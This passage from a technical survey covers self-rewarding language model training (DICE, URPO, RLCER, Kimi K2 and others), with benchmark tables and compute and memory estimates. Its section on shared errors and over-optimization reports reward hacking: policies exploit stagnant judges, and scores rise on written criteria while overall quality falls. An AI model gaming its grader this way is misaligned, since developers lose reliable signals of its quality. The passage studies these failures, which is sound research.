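| Average response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The network improved at both answering and grading, but its responses became 2.3 times as long, and the win rates are not adjusted for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the gain. Grading improved only slightly, and most of the network's skill at it came from the initial examples. Without them, its agreement with people was 65.1%. Human preferences therefore entered training at the start, and the later rounds extended them to new prompts.

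The gains were smallest in mathematics and logic, where a judge has to check whether an answer is correct, not just how well it is presented. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) cites the same weakness in self-rewarding methods and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead. Meta-Rewarding has the model judge its own judgements as well as its answers. The rationale, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, is that once the judge stops improving, it no longer gives useful feedback and the policy learns to exploit it.

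For comparison, the DICE paper also ran its training loop with the policy grading each response with a whole-number score from 0 to 5, without special training as a judge. The length-adjusted win rate of Zephyr-7B-beta rose from 12.7% to 15.4% in the first round and fell to 14.1% in the second. Llama-3-8B improved in both rounds, reaching 21.8%, but remained well below its win rate with DICE. The paper suggests that the scores may be too coarse to separate good responses.

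### Training both roles at once

Systems from 2025 and 2026 often update the answering and grading roles together, and most of them tie the grader to evidence that the network doesn't produce. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one set of weights on three kinds of task with GRPO. For mathematics and code, a program checks the answer. For preference data, the model scores several responses, and its reward is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For open-ended requests, the model writes eight responses, scores them all in a single prompt, and trains on those scores. These requests are added only after 100 steps, so that the model learns to judge first. The method has no KL penalty and therefore no reference model.

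The researchers compared URPO with two policies that trained on separate, frozen reward models, starting from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Source of rewards for open-ended requests | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scalar head | 36.4% | 32.1% |
| Separate generative reward model | 42.2% | 32.7% |
| The policy itself | 44.8% | 35.7% |

With Qwen3-8B, URPO scored 2.5 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.2 points lower on mathematics. Training collapsed on the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, so Lu and colleagues switched to a version of the model with extra training in reasoning.

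The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights. URPO's policy also trained directly on the preference data, whereas only the reward models trained on it in the other two setups. Learning to rank responses may have improved the policy's answers regardless of which model graded them.

The claim that URPO makes a better judge also needs qualifying, because the version that scored 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the separate generative reward model, was trained only on preferences and reasoning and never used its own grades as rewards. A version trained with its own grades and reasoning problems but no preference data reached only 62.4%, not far above the untrained model's 57.2%. Self-grading evidently can't replace outside preferences for a model that starts without much skill as a judge.

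*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLCER, which divides grading between two models. The policy solves mathematics problems and also writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding digressions. A separate frozen model decides whether each solution meets each criterion. A criterion counts only if some solutions meet it and others don't, and if the correlation between meeting it and reaching the correct answer is above 0.2. The policy therefore gets no reward for writing criteria that all its solutions already meet.

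Across seven reasoning benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 48.3% with RLCER and 46.9% with rewards for correct answers alone. The 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 42.9% and 42.1%. These gains are modest for a method that needs extra generation at every step. Sheng and colleagues also trained a policy on the criteria without directly rewarding correct answers, and it still improved. Random scores in place of the criteria brought no improvement. Correct answers still influenced the policy trained on the criteria, because they determined which criteria counted.

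Developers of large models have adopted the idea too. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own verdicts, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. Voting over six verdicts raised the model's RewardBench score from 87.0% to 89.6%. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer behind the Kimi brand, reports that its K2 model acts as its own critic on tasks without checkable answers. According to Nain in *Kimi K2*, the critic first learns from preference data, then compares responses in pairs against written criteria, and keeps training on problems whose answers a program can check. The hope is that staying accurate on checkable problems will keep the critic accurate on the others.

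*AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about sound, uses a copy of the policy as the critic and updates the copy only periodically. The critic compares lines of reasoning for the same question, and each one's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The policy's reward is this score multiplied by a weight, plus a reward for a correct answer. The critic is mainly useful for distinguishing between lines of reasoning that earn the same outcome reward.

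| System | Roles that share weights | What stays fixed | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Answering, implicit reward | Previous policy, within a round | Original preference pairs, length penalty |
| Self-rewarding | Answering, judging | Model that writes the prompts | Human rankings at the start |
| URPO | Answering, ranking | Nothing | Preference data, checkable answers |
| RLCER | Reasoning, writing criteria | Model that applies the criteria | Correct answers |
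| Kimi K2 | Answering, criticizing | Some of the criteria | Preference data, checkable answers |
| *AudioRSI* | Reasoning, comparing | Critic, between refreshes | Correct answers |

### Shared errors and over-optimization

A network that has learned a false date may write it in an answer and then approve it when grading. Using a separate reward model may not solve this, because developers often build it from the same base model as the policy, and it may have learned the same date. Outside evidence helps only with errors it can reveal. For example, RLCER's check against correct answers would catch a tendency that leads to wrong results, but not one that makes a correct solution hard to read.

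A grader that changes along with the policy might also become more lenient. In RLCER, when the researchers stopped rewarding the policy for writing useful criteria, the criteria became easier to meet, so its reasoning scores rose, but the criteria's correlation with correct answers stayed flat. With that reward, the correlation rose and the scores fell.

A frozen grader has the opposite problem of falling behind the policy, as the fixed grader did in the PRIME experiments. The problem also arises when separate networks answer and grade. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains one network to answer and another to write criteria, and trains them together because fixed criteria stop distinguishing between responses as the policy improves.

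*RLVP* (2026) used a policy as its own critic to look for violations of procedural rules, on tasks where every attempt failed. Penalties from a rule written as code trained the policy successfully in every run. The critic caught every violation that the coded rule caught, but its penalties taught the policy nothing. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so *RLVP* attributes the failure to the critic's false alarm rate of about 6% rather than to drift. If 2 of 100 actions break a rule, a critic that catches both and wrongly flags 6% of the rest raises about eight alarms, six of them false. The same kind of critic was useful for finding violations afterwards, when a person could discard the false alarms.

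Repeated training on a model's own outputs doesn't always amplify its quirks. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait such as misanthropy, then ran repeated rounds of DPO on it. The trait did not get stronger when each round restarted from the initial model. DICE and self-rewarding models instead continue from the latest policy, so errors have more chance to build up.

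Over-optimization, where the policy's score rises while its quality falls, happens with separate judges too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies to satisfy written criteria, then had judges from several model families compare them with the original model. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained policies, but those assessing the responses as a whole preferred the original. The gains were mostly on criteria for whether something is present, such as completeness. A stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the criteria left out important kinds of failure. The policies described earlier that were trained against small generative judges also improved for a while, then lost hundreds of Elo points.

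These results don't establish whether one network or two fails sooner, since the studies used different tasks, graders and amounts of training. Zephyr declined by only about 1 point in its second round of training on its own verdicts. A second round of DPO on the original pairs, without self-grading, overtrained the same model and did more damage, cutting its win rate from 13.4% to 5.0%.

### What each kind of grade costs

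Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 trillion operations to read a 1,000-token response. Writing takes the same number of operations per token but is much slower, because the model must finish each token before it can start the next. The times below leave out the prompt and assume a processor that performs 150 trillion operations per second and reads 2 terabytes of memory per second.

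| Grader | Reads | Writes | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 1,000 tokens | nothing | 16 trillion | 0.1 s |
| Implicit reward | 1,000 tokens, twice | nothing | 32 trillion | 0.2 s |
| Probability of Yes | 1,000 tokens | nothing | 16 trillion | 0.1 s |
| Verdict after 500 tokens of reasoning | 1,000 tokens | 500 tokens | 24 trillion | 4 s |
| 32 such verdicts | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 272 trillion | 4 s |

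A written verdict takes fewer operations than an implicit reward but about 20 times as long. Writing the 32 verdicts in parallel takes no longer than writing one, because the processor spends most of its time fetching the network's weights from memory. For the same reason, the difference in time between reading and writing is smaller on a busy server that grades many responses at once. Scoring several responses in one prompt, as URPO does, also spreads the writing time over all of them.

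Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already computes both probabilities in the implicit reward, so the current policy's implicit reward requires no extra computation. But the policy already maximizes that reward, so a useful implicit reward has to come from another policy, such as an earlier or separately trained one. This requires at least one more forward pass.

Sharing weights saves less memory than one might expect. In 16-bit numbers, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB to run but roughly 128 GB to train with a standard optimizer, which stores several extra numbers for every parameter. Leaving out the memory for intermediate results, the totals are:

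| Setup | Memory |
|---|---|
| Policy, reference model and frozen reward model | 160 GB |
| Policy that grades itself, with reference model | 144 GB |
| Policy that grades itself, without reference model | 128 GB |
| Policy, reference model and a separate grader that keeps learning | 272 GB |

Using one network to both answer and grade saves only a tenth of the memory when the alternative is a frozen reward model, and less if that model is smaller than the policy. It saves nearly half when the alternative is training a second network. Methods that work in rounds, such as DICE, can also save memory by finishing all the grading before they load the optimizer.

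Training an explicit reward model takes fairly little compute. One pass through 60,000 pairs of 1,000-token responses takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 11 hours on the processor assumed above. The larger expense is collecting new labels once the policy has changed and produces new kinds of responses. When a policy grades itself, training it also updates the grader without extra computation, but without new labels nothing ensures that the grader becomes more accurate.

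With an implicit reward, the developer must also store the reference model for as long as the scores are in use. In DICE, each round's score depends on the two latest policies, so reproducing a label from an earlier round requires both policies used in that round. A scalar head needs only the grader's weights, while a stated verdict needs those weights and the wording of the question.
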